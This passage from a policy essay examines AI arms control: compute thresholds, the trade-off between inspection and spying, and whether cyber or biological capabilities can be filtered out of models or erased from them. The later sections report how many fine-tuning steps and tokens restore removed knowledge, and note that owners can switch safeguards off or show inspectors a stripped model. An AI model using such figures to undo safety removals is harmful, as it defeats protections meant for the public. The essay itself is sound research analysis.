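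The strength of this reply depends on the agreement's purpose. A threshold meant to follow the leading models has to rise as training runs grow, about fivefold a year at the current pace, but one meant to keep a particular capability out of reach has to fall by a factor of three or more each year. If a certain level of skill at breaking into networks would put a small nuclear force at risk, the state that owns that force gains little from the existence of better models elsewhere, unless those models help repair the networks first.

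Training compute also doesn't count the extra computing that models do before answering. Erben and colleagues conclude that this extra computing has helped weaken the link between pre-training compute and what a model can do. A limit on the total number of chips would restrict some of it, because running a large model at length for many users takes many chips, but would do little to constrain a state that needs only a few copies for one military task.

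Small specialised systems are the most serious problem. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed people at the task after training with fewer than 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, tried to deal with such systems by setting the reporting threshold at 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequences, compared with 10²⁶ for most other models. To set the lower threshold, officials had to decide that one kind of AI was more dangerous than another, which is the judgment that compute limits are supposed to avoid.

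The same problem affects second-strike forces. A program that detects a submarine by its sound or spots a missile truck in a photograph might need far less compute than a leading language model. Low limits on training compute might slow the development of general-purpose models that attack networks without affecting such a program.

### Gupta and Reddie's alternative

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) base their case against American policy mainly on small military systems. The title refers to the belief that an AI system is dangerous mainly in proportion to the compute used to build it. They point out that Ukraine's military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than a leading data-centre chip. They also cite a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to locate radars and missile equipment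 on American and allied destroyers.

Their other objection is political. Officials never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, so they had no fixed standard for defending a limit when companies complained. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued a framework that used compute to control the spread of AI chips and models. Within four months it announced it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the government approved sales of powerful Nvidia chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

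Gupta and Reddie propose to define weaponization instead. An AI system would count as weaponized through its "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" to do any of the following:

- cause physical, digital or psychological harm
- create an asymmetric advantage in conflict
- materially facilitate either of these effects

Whether a model qualifies does not depend on the amount of compute. A model that can produce working attacks on unknown software flaws would qualify, whatever its developer intended, but a crop-monitoring model would not if it needed substantial retraining to find military targets. Government-run tests would measure these abilities under realistic conditions, and officials would adjust compute thresholds to match the results.

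Gupta and Reddie make a strong case that compute is a poor measure of military danger, but their definition brings back the difficulties of sorting by capability and by use, because a system can qualify on either ground. Claude Mythos Preview would count as weaponized even when people use it only to repair software. The definition also doesn't separate stabilizing systems from destabilizing ones. Software that helped a small nuclear power hide its launchers could give that country an asymmetric advantage, but it would also make a first strike against the country less tempting. Gupta and Reddie were writing about export controls and misuse, so they didn't need to draw that distinction. They concede that developers could train their models to do well on the tests, and that people would disagree about what the tests should measure.

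### Compute as a warning sign

A compute threshold needs less justification if it is used only to give warning. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute on covered chips. Both could still build whatever they liked, but an undeclared run above the threshold would be a violation. Laboratories and data centres would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a jointly governed technical body would compare those records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong.

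Daley defends training compute as the thing to monitor for now. A large training run needs chips, power and coordination, so it leaves evidence before the model is finished. But Daley does not consider training compute a permanent proxy, since models can gain new abilities from extra computation during use, without a new training run. The parties would therefore have to change what they monitor as the technology changed.

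Even this modest agreement could expose secrets. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, monitors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are running. The same information could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Even a series of reports limited to whether a site complied could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. The other side could also store the data and analyse it later with better AI.

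Daley expects these fears to reinforce each other. A government that worries about spying releases less data, which leaves its rival less certain that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country then use that uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the first government worry even more about spying.

Negotiators faced a similar problem in early 1963, during talks on banning all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. No instrument could determine how much doubt each government should accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

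As a partial remedy, Daley proposes monitoring that reveals only whether the inspected country is complying, and that lets the country check what the monitors collected and kept. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work against a determined state.

Advance warning of large training runs could calm an arms race, because governments that expect to hear about a rival's runs have less need to assume the worst. But it could also frighten governments that already fear falling behind. They would learn from a rival's declaration when its next model was coming, and perhaps where to attack to stop it.

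The agreement also needs two willing governments. Daley assumes that neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If one did, the leader would have little reason to provide the warning, though the country behind would still welcome it.

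## The case that no line could be verified

Daley's worry that monitors will double as spies applies to more than data centres. Whether an agreement limits capabilities, uses, postures or computing power, each government has to check that the other is complying. Some scholars believe that no such check can work for AI, because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would expose more secrets than a government could accept.

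### What else an inspector sees

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating can't by itself explain why governments sign so few arms control agreements. A state can prove that it is complying by letting its rival inspect, but the rival then sees other things too. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

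Coe and Vaynman model this as a bargain between two states. One could arm in secret, and the other watches for signs of it. A deal saves them the cost of an arms race or a war, and the watching state can use part of that saving to reward the other for complying. Leaving aside a small discount for delay, the other state complies when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

*S* is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance. λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *G* is the gain from being armed, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is what a cheater expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

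Suppose, for illustration, that *S* is 10, λ is 0.1, *G* is 40 and *k* is 0.5. The gain from cheating is then 3.5. If the watching state detects 10 percent of attempts, the expected loss from cheating is 1.9 and the deal fails. If inspectors raise detection to 30 percent, the expected loss is 3.7 and the deal holds. But if the inspectors also learn enough to make a surprise attack worth 5 to the watching state, that state will honour the deal only if it keeps at least 5 of the saving for itself. This halves the reward, so the expected loss drops to 1.85 and the deal fails again. More inspection might restore the deal, but the inspectors would also learn more.

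Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections to confirm Germany's. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only arms that each superpower could monitor without entering the other's territory.

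### Distinguishability and integration

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make the trade-off worst. Almost all technology has both military and civilian uses, and every modern arms control agreement has limited something with some civilian value, so dual use alone can't explain why states control some technologies and not others. Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference with two properties.

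Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military applications from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the military and civilian versions come from separate development programmes, where their owners deploy them, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. Inspectors have to look more closely as distinguishability falls.

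Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspector learns about matters outside the agreement. An inspector who visits a commercial drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones could also discover weaknesses shared by the country's other military drones, how many more drones the factory could build in a war, and trade secrets valuable to a competitor.

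The two properties give four combinations.

| Military and civilian versions | Use | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Long-range rockets after 1970 | The superpowers limited missiles without on-site inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Nuclear technology | States accepted intrusive inspections |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Warships | The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 relied on intelligence services |
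| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Space technology after 1970 | Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". An agreement there needs close inspection, and close inspection gives too much away.

They tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from firearms to software for breaking into computers. Some changed category over time, which makes 29 cases. Five fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and that treaty had no inspections to expose the secret Soviet programme.

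The space talks are the closest parallel to AI. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, much as a model that finds software flaws can help fix or exploit them. In talks that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans replied that they would never use it as a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections risked disclosing sensitive information about military and civilian space systems.

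### Why "general-purpose" is not enough of an explanation

In a 2025 chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe object to the common explanation that AI is hard for states to control because it is dual-use or general-purpose. States have regulated nuclear and chemical technology, even though the same plant can often serve civilian or military purposes. They could do so partly because nuclear and chemical weapons have only a narrow military role, so an inspector learns little about the rest of a country's forces. States have also been able to limit aircraft and ships, which have many uses, because the military ones look different from the civilian ones.

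Any sign of what an AI system is for lies deep in its code, and armies, banks and hospitals are all adopting the technology. For these reasons, Vaynman and Volpe conclude that agreements limiting AI itself will fail, even if rivals want them and even after people understand AI's effects better.

This conclusion rests on only five cases, and the data set contains nothing quite like AI. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that improve weapons without being weapons themselves, including electricity, semiconductors and high-performance computers. They would have put all three in the dead zone, and no treaty limits any of them. But they acknowledge that counting such cases would exaggerate the effect of technology, since states had little to gain from limiting electricity in the first place. In 2025 they described AI as this kind of enabling technology. Putting AI in the dead zone is therefore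 an extrapolation, though a reasonable one, since cyber weapons are also software.

The theory also holds everything except technology constant. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that political upheaval inside a rival state, such as a change of leader, can make an agreement possible. Governments that expect deception sometimes take a calculated risk at such moments and accept intensive verification. There is reason to expect failure when a technology is in the dead zone, but states may accept more exposure when they badly want a deal.

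### Inspecting a reactor and inspecting an AI developer

Nuclear technology shows how much low integration helps verification. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so outsiders can locate the plant without knowing its purpose. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 dealt with this by letting states without nuclear weapons enrich uranium as long as the International Atomic Energy Agency could inspect their plants.

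West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear industrial secrets. They mentioned no danger to their army, because a reactor has little to do with tanks or aircraft. They also recognised that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, giving Moscow less reason to attack.

An inspector at an AI company would probably need a model's algorithms, its training data and the plans for deploying it to find out whether the model was meant for breaking into a rival's nuclear command network. The company's customers might include a bank, a hospital and an army's supply office. If an inspector working for a rival found a weakness in the model, the rival would know of a weakness in all three.

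*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper by a researcher at OpenAI, notes that nuclear materials leave a detectable footprint, which helps inspectors do their work while states protect their secrets. A model's parameters, by contrast, fit in a relatively small file that someone could move without anyone noticing.

Inspecting AI may not require giving so much away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent kinds of check, from monitoring devices in data centres to interviews with staff, that could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI while keeping models, data and code confidential. Many of the technical checks have not yet been built or seriously tested. Whistleblower programmes could start sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The proposal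 covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it leaves out a small model for recognising missile launchers. The paper also acknowledges that checking compliance with a technical rule doesn't show whether the rule reduces the danger.

### How distinguishability changes from development to deployment

Vaynman and Volpe give each technology a single distinguishability rating in any given period, while Hickey rates AI separately at each stage, from gathering inputs to deploying a finished system. The ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but they help show where an agreement might work.

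| Stage | What an observer examines | How easy it is to tell military from civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Algorithms | Very hard |
| Inputs | Data | Hard |
| Inputs | Computing power | Hard to moderate |
| Trained model | Range of abilities | Harder as the model becomes more general |
| Complete system | Software | Moderate |
| Complete system | Hardware | Easy |
| Deployment | Specialisation | Easier if military and civilian versions differ more |

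Training data may be more informative than the general rating suggests. A small collection of satellite images of missile launchers, used to refine a model, would reveal a good deal about the developer's plans, although the vast general collection used in pre-training reveals little. But refining a model is cheap, so a state could pass an inspection with a civilian model and convert it afterwards.

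Hardware is easier to judge because it limits what a system can do. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to deploy Aegis, a ship-based missile defence system, in the Black Sea. Aegis could stop short- and medium-range missiles but would have done little against Russia's own, so its deployment signalled concern about Iran. Hickey expects more general AI to weaken such signals, since software that predicts the path of a medium-range missile may also work on a longer-range one. The interceptor would still need enough range to reach it.

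Hickey therefore considers limits on weapons platforms more practical than limits on models. The precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which American and Soviet inspectors counted missiles, read their serial numbers and watched crews destroy them. Inspectors could do the same for uncrewed submarines, but software updates would make it hard to confirm which AI model each one carried.

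AI might also make other checks easier. If a model compared satellite pictures, radar and sound recordings, a cheating state would have to fake all of them consistently. Hickey leaves open whether this would outweigh the false information that AI makes easier to produce.

### Dodge and Hochberg's case for denial

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take a similar view of the technology but reach a much more combative conclusion. They call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that negotiators can count and cap. In their example, one model writes a legal brief in the morning, drafts a fraudulent email campaign at noon and helps design proteins in the evening, but an inspector would see no change in anyone's inventory. They say the real competition is over computing power, chip factories, skilled people and electricity.

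They also expect China to sign an agreement and then cheat, while American courts and institutions would make the United States comply. They recommend that the United States act alone to deny China and its partners the inputs to advanced AI. It would restrict chips, cloud services, software, designs and the movement of experts, and press its allies to help.

Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Anthropic's Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing the category-error argument, and that they edited it. The section's ideas and structure came from a conversation between one of them and the model. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but one of its main claims fits badly with the evidence around it. They accuse both the American and the Chinese policy statements of July 2025 of treating AI as weapons to count and cap. Yet by their own account, the United States wanted to win an economic race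 with less regulation and China proposed international cooperation and technology sharing, neither of which is a plan to count and cap weapons.

Their historical evidence points to a problem with enforcement rather than verification. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War, but also say that the other signatories knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond. Better inspection would not have helped, and a government that ignores breaches of a treaty might ignore breaches of its export controls too.

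Dodge and Hochberg state that model files, talent, electricity and hours of chip time are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", yet they base much of their policy on controlling chips. The two positions are partly compatible, because a country can refuse to sell chips without inspecting anyone, but a treaty ceiling would require it to know how many chips its rival has.

But a refusal to sell works only if the seller can find out where its chips end up. Dodge and Hochberg report that Singapore charged three men in 2025 for allegedly misrepresenting the destination of servers with restricted chips, and that at least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. Stopping this would require records of who owns each chip, checks on cloud customers and probably visits to data centres, all of which are forms of inspection. Dodge and Hochberg even want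 the controls to cover chips already sold. They support their estimate that the West's advantage could last five to ten years by citing the study by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, which argues that regulators can detect and count chips.

The claim that no line could be verified is easier to defend if it means that outsiders can't see what a chip is being used for. That would be a serious obstacle to a treaty on military uses of AI, but a much smaller one to a limit on the number of chips.

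Denial also has a different purpose from arms control. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to keep a military advantage over China, including the ability to prevail as a conflict escalates. That advantage might deter an attack, but it gives China a strong reason to build up its own industry and little reason to feel secure. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, compares a Chinese government facing decisive defeat in the AI race to Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of desperation.

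### Judging behaviour instead of possession

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when states can't verify limits on a technology, they should try to manage behaviour whose effects others can observe. For example, two governments could agree not to break into each other's nuclear command networks. Neither would have to inspect the other's AI, and the agreement would apply whether a person or a model carried out the intrusion.

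This avoids much of the problem with secrets, but like other rules about uses, it works only after a violation and does little against hidden activity such as tracking submarines. The victim of an intrusion also has to work out who was responsible. Hickey points out that a state may enter a network for defensive reasons and later use the same access to attack, so a victim that detects an intrusion may still not know whether its purpose is defensive.

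### Making military AI look different

In a 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe propose a more ambitious remedy, in which the leading states and companies could agree to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. They would form an "AI cartel", a small group that sets standards for its members and denies advanced military AI to outsiders who don't follow those standards. Military systems might have to carry a digital watermark, run on distinctive chips, stay on isolated networks or produce a human-readable record of their reasoning.

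Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join mainly for commercial reasons. Governments are large customers and can refuse to buy from a company that ignores the standards. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

Their precedent is the way missiles became distinguishable from space rockets. In 1962 American intelligence analysts reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the United States asked to inspect both kinds of site, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. Over the following years both countries moved their missiles into underground silos, while their space rockets grew larger and stayed on launch pads above ground. By 1971 American analysts could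 easily tell the two apart, and in the missile talks of that decade the United States stopped asking for inspections.

The two countries separated their rockets for practical reasons, not to reassure each other. Silos protected missiles from attack, and space agencies wanted to lift heavier loads. Armed forces also have a practical reason to separate some of their AI. As Hickey notes, a drone has to react quickly and can't carry much computing hardware, so it needs different models from an office assistant. That reason is weaker for military planning and weapons research, which can use the same large models as civilian work.

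Commercial incentives currently work against keeping military and commercial models separate. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, told the news site Defense One that some companies were offering models to the military that had already been trained on commercial data, rather than models trained only on military data (AI Now Institute, *Researchers sound alarm on dual use AI for defense*). Khlaaf, West and Whittaker add in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that debate about AI and weapons of mass destruction has drawn attention away from present military uses in intelligence, surveillance and targeting. These are also the uses most relevant to finding a rival's missiles.

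More importantly, software is harder to verify than rockets. A satellite can photograph a silo, and nobody can turn a silo into a launch pad overnight. A watermark is visible only to someone with access to the system, and the system's owner could run an unmarked copy elsewhere. Finding a watermark would show that a system is military, but an unmarked system could still be military. Separate chips and isolated data centres would be more like silos because they are physical, but a state could still secretly run a military model in a commercial data centre.

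Even a reliable label for military AI would only partly show whether a system is stabilizing. Missiles in silos and missiles on submarines are both plainly military, yet they have very different effects on a rival's fear of a first strike. Similarly, a rival could not tell from the label whether an AI system hides its owner's launchers or searches for another country's.

Vaynman and Volpe say their proposal requires that no member can keep a secret advantage for long or gain much from one, and that the rules do not expose company secrets that would weaken a member's strategic position. The last condition is hard to reconcile with the plan's regular audits of military AI systems and its monitoring of the places where developers build them. Unless auditors could confirm the agreed markings without examining the systems themselves, members would face the same exposure that put AI in the dead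 zone.

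## Whether one capability can be separated from the rest of a model

Even with perfect inspections, a treaty banning a dangerous capability would work only if developers could build models without it. They would have to measure the capability, then withhold or remove it, and still have a model that people wanted to use.

### Why test scores rise together

The statistical case against separation comes from test scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared 77 language models from 21 families. The tests covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. They used principal component analysis, which looks for a few weighted sums of the scores that account for most of the differences between models. With three components, a model's score on any test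 is roughly

score ≈ *a*₁*S*₁ + *a*₂*S*₂ + *a*₃*S*₃

The *S* values describe the model and the *a* values describe the test. The first component, which is close to an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation between models, and all three together accounted for about 97 percent. Within a family of similar models, the first component rose by about the same amount each time training compute grew by a given factor. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), such components predict performance more accurately than compute or model size does.

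The third component mainly reflected programming. The 77 models included some trained specially on code, so programming ability can evidently vary a little independently of other abilities.

Later studies found the same general pattern. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined 39 models and 14 tests and compared the result to the *g* factor in psychology, the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests, where 1 means that both tests rank the models in the same order. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for tests in different ones.

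The number of factors a researcher finds depends on which tests and models they choose. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study by Ilić, which found one general factor, with another by Burnell and colleagues, which found three.

### What a common factor leaves open

Newer models trained with more compute tend to do better on everything, so comparing models from many different years produces high correlations however little the abilities have to do with each other. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of its general level, which has variance *V* across models, and an independent part with variance *W*. The correlation between the tests is then

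*V* / (*V* + *W*)

Suppose *W* is 1. If the models differ enough that *V* is 9, the correlation is 0.9. If the models all come from the same few months and *V* is only 1, the correlation is 0.5. In both cases, neither ability depends on the other.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can't improve one capability without improving the rest. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but scores look much the same because customers want all of them and developers work on each.

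Epoch AI's analysis found one large component that explained about half the variance, and a second that was barely distinguishable from noise. The models that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. They were good at operating computers but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and Epoch AI treats the fact that exceptional mathematics did not follow automatically as slight evidence for the contingent world.

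Correlations across existing models are also weak evidence of whether developers could deliberately remove one capability. Most developers were not trying to do this, as a treaty would require, but to make their models good at everything.

### Programming and breaking into software

Skill at attacking software is the AI capability that matters most for nuclear command networks. Anthropic attributes Claude Mythos Preview's skill to general progress, but *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests that targeted training was responsible. If so, developers might be able to build models without the skill by omitting that training.

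General progress clearly explains some of the improvement in models' cyber abilities. The AI Security Institute has tested successive models since 2023 and found that the best ones in 2024 could barely complete beginners' tasks. Some sceptics cited by Epoch AI point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. Anthropic says it did not specifically train a later model, Claude Opus 5, for cyber tasks, yet Opus 5 outperformed its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on them.

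Claude Opus 5 provides some of the best evidence that one capability can be separated from the rest of a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that it set records on tests of coding and office work but did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on cybersecurity. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at turning them into working exploits. So a model can lead on ordinary programming tests without leading on exploits. The reason is unclear, since Mythos 5 may simply be more capable in ways those coding tests don't measure.

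Anthropic has also tried to limit cyber skill during training. ITPro quotes the company as saying that, with Claude Opus 4.7, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by thezvi, reports that the finished model was more capable overall than Opus 4.6 but about equal in cyber skill. The effort may have worked, or cyber skill may have failed to improve for unrelated reasons. To find out, Anthropic would need to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the effort. It is also easier to keep a skill from growing than to remove one that a model already has.

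Withholding an ability from users is much simpler than removing it from the model. Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners and Fable 5 for everyone else, with safeguards on Fable 5 that block high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks. Safeguards can be fairly specific. Those on Opus 5 allow a user to search source code for flaws but block the writing of exploits. However, the ability remains in the network, and whoever controls the model can switch the safeguards off. A rival government would have to assume that the armed forces of the owner's country had done so.

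### Attack and defence in cryptography

Some abilities may be impossible to divide into a dangerous part and a useful part. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers, produced with unreleased Claude models, on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand future quantum computers. Otto (2026) explains in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that one paper described a new attack and the other three strengthened confidence in a slower alternative.

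A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the codes rely on certain problems about these grids being hard to solve. Structured lattices have an extra algebraic pattern that makes the codes efficient but that attackers can exploit, as the new attack does. For a structured component of size *n*, the computation the attack needs grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of independent cryptographers. If it were exactly *n* to the power log₂ *n*, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise it from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, whereas computation that grew as 2ⁿ would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

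The attack does not break the two American standards that use structured lattices. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even their smallest versions. Other known attacks need far fewer, though they are still impractical. But the panel expects the new attack to improve.

CIRG considers the three supporting papers, which concern unstructured lattices, meaningful evidence that codes of this kind are secure. CIRG also asks AI companies to report which systems resisted their attacks and how hard they tried to break them. Cryptographers trust a code largely because capable people have tried and failed to break it. A ban on models that can find such attacks would therefore also deprive governments of a way to learn which codes are safe for their own military messages.

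Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported similar work with Mythos Preview, which weakened a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK before any working system relied on it.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

The evidence for separation is stronger in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would lack dangerous knowledge if its developers removed the relevant documents before training. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text, and filtered the text for all but one model.

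The stricter filter discarded any document that contained several terms from a list of suspicious terms, which removed about 8 percent of the documents. A more selective version, used in the last part of training, ran those documents through a small AI classifier and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

To measure the result, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice biology questions as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. Random guessing would score 25 percent, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately.

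On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss on tests of common sense, reading or subjects other than biology. The filtered models also substantially resisted training meant to restore the knowledge, through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

These results come from small models that were not very capable, and the test measured knowledge of facts rather than the ability to carry out a project. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied along with a question. The durability is also modest by a government's standards, because each attempt to restore the knowledge took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that gathering suitable material might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert effort. A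 defence ministry could manage that, even if a small group might not.

### Confining and erasing knowledge

Filters make mistakes, and strict ones also discard useful material. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead let the model learn everything but confined the unwanted knowledge to a part of the network they could delete.

Researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. When the model read an article labelled as biology, training adjusted only the reserved part. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off so the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

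The method works well even when some labels are missing. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a small bilingual model after leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The remaining network was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or about 0.7 percent of the unlabelled text. This is probably because once the reserved part began to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly adjusted that part too.

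They then compared how much further training each version of the Wikipedia model needed before it knew as much biology as an unfiltered model.

| Method | When developers apply it | Training steps until the knowledge returned | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing biology from a finished model | After training | 50 | 13 million |
| Removing biology articles | Before training | 325 | 85 million |
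| Also removing medicine, chemistry and earth science | Before training | 350 | 92 million |
| Confining biology, then deleting it | During training | 350 | 92 million |

Confinement was thus as durable as the strictest filter, and it kept more of the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. It required the equivalent of 5 or 6 percent more compute. But the model was very small by current standards, and the researchers measured how well it predicted text about biology, not whether it could perform a dangerous task.

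The effects of unlearning, which erases knowledge from a finished model, lasted only a seventh as long. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier unlearning methods generally failed within a few hundred training steps, sometimes even when no one was trying to undo them. They say this is because training a finished model rarely changes its internal knowledge deeply.

Recent work tries to remove knowledge more thoroughly from finished models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses networks divided into sections called experts, only some of which are active for each token. The method moves hazardous biology knowledge into new experts and then deletes them. Deletion alone left between 30.5 and 36.6 points of the biology test score in the rest of the network, and a further cleaning step removed this remainder. Shilov and colleagues' masking rule worked poorly here on its own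 because it leaves in place the knowledge the network already has.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims to make the removal of a capability last. Its method finds the internal units that change when a model starts to learn forbidden material, then pushes them into a state in which further training barely affects them. An agreement would need something like this, since a removal that the owner can quickly reverse would not reassure a rival.

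### Facts and skills

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering training data worked for scientific knowledge, while other researchers had less success filtering out toxic text and sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, so a developer can find and remove them. A tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge, so it can arise from almost anything in the training data.

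A model's skill at breaking into software may be only partly separable from its other abilities. Filtering might remove the factual part, such as knowledge of known weaknesses. The rest consists of reading code closely, working out what a program will do in unusual conditions and trying again after a failure. Programmers need the same abilities to repair a flaw, and a model learns them from ordinary code.

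The Spanish experiment suggests that skills, as well as facts, can sometimes be separated from the rest of a model. The researchers removed nearly all of the model's ability to speak Spanish without destroying its English. It helped that Spanish text is easy to recognise and that English doesn't depend on it. Whether an ability can be separated seems to depend on whether it has its own training material and whether other abilities rely on it.

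Knowledge of pathogens is the best candidate for removal so far, but removing it would do little for strategic stability because it has little bearing on a first strike. The ability to disable a command network matters far more, and it is much harder to separate from the abilities a model needs for useful work.

An owner who removes a capability from one model may still keep another that has it. Shilov and colleagues point out that their method produces two models from one training run, one with the dual-use knowledge and one without. They see this as an advantage because medical researchers could use the complete model. But a government could also show inspectors the restricted model and give its armed forces the complete one.

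### Systems built for one task

These difficulties mostly disappear for narrow systems, which developers build for a single task. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played better than any human, but Epoch AI notes that it was "nonsense to ask it to do anything else". A government could therefore have banned AlphaGo without losing any capability other than playing Go.

Developers who train a program on sonar recordings to recognise missile submarines choose its task in advance. Its purpose is clear from its training data, and banning it would not affect office software. Narrow systems therefore meet the conditions of separability and advance knowledge about as well as missiles do. Finding hidden forces may require only narrow systems, so a capability list could cover some of the most worrying military uses of AI even if nobody learns to separate the capabilities of a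 general-purpose model.

Such a list would still have gaps. Inspectors would have to find a small program that is easy to copy, and a navy with a submarine detector could also use it to check how well its own submarines are hidden. General-purpose models may also take over tasks that once needed specialized systems, as language models did with many kinds of text processing. Banning a narrow system would achieve little if a general-purpose model could do the same job or write the program itself.

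### Results that would make capability lists workable

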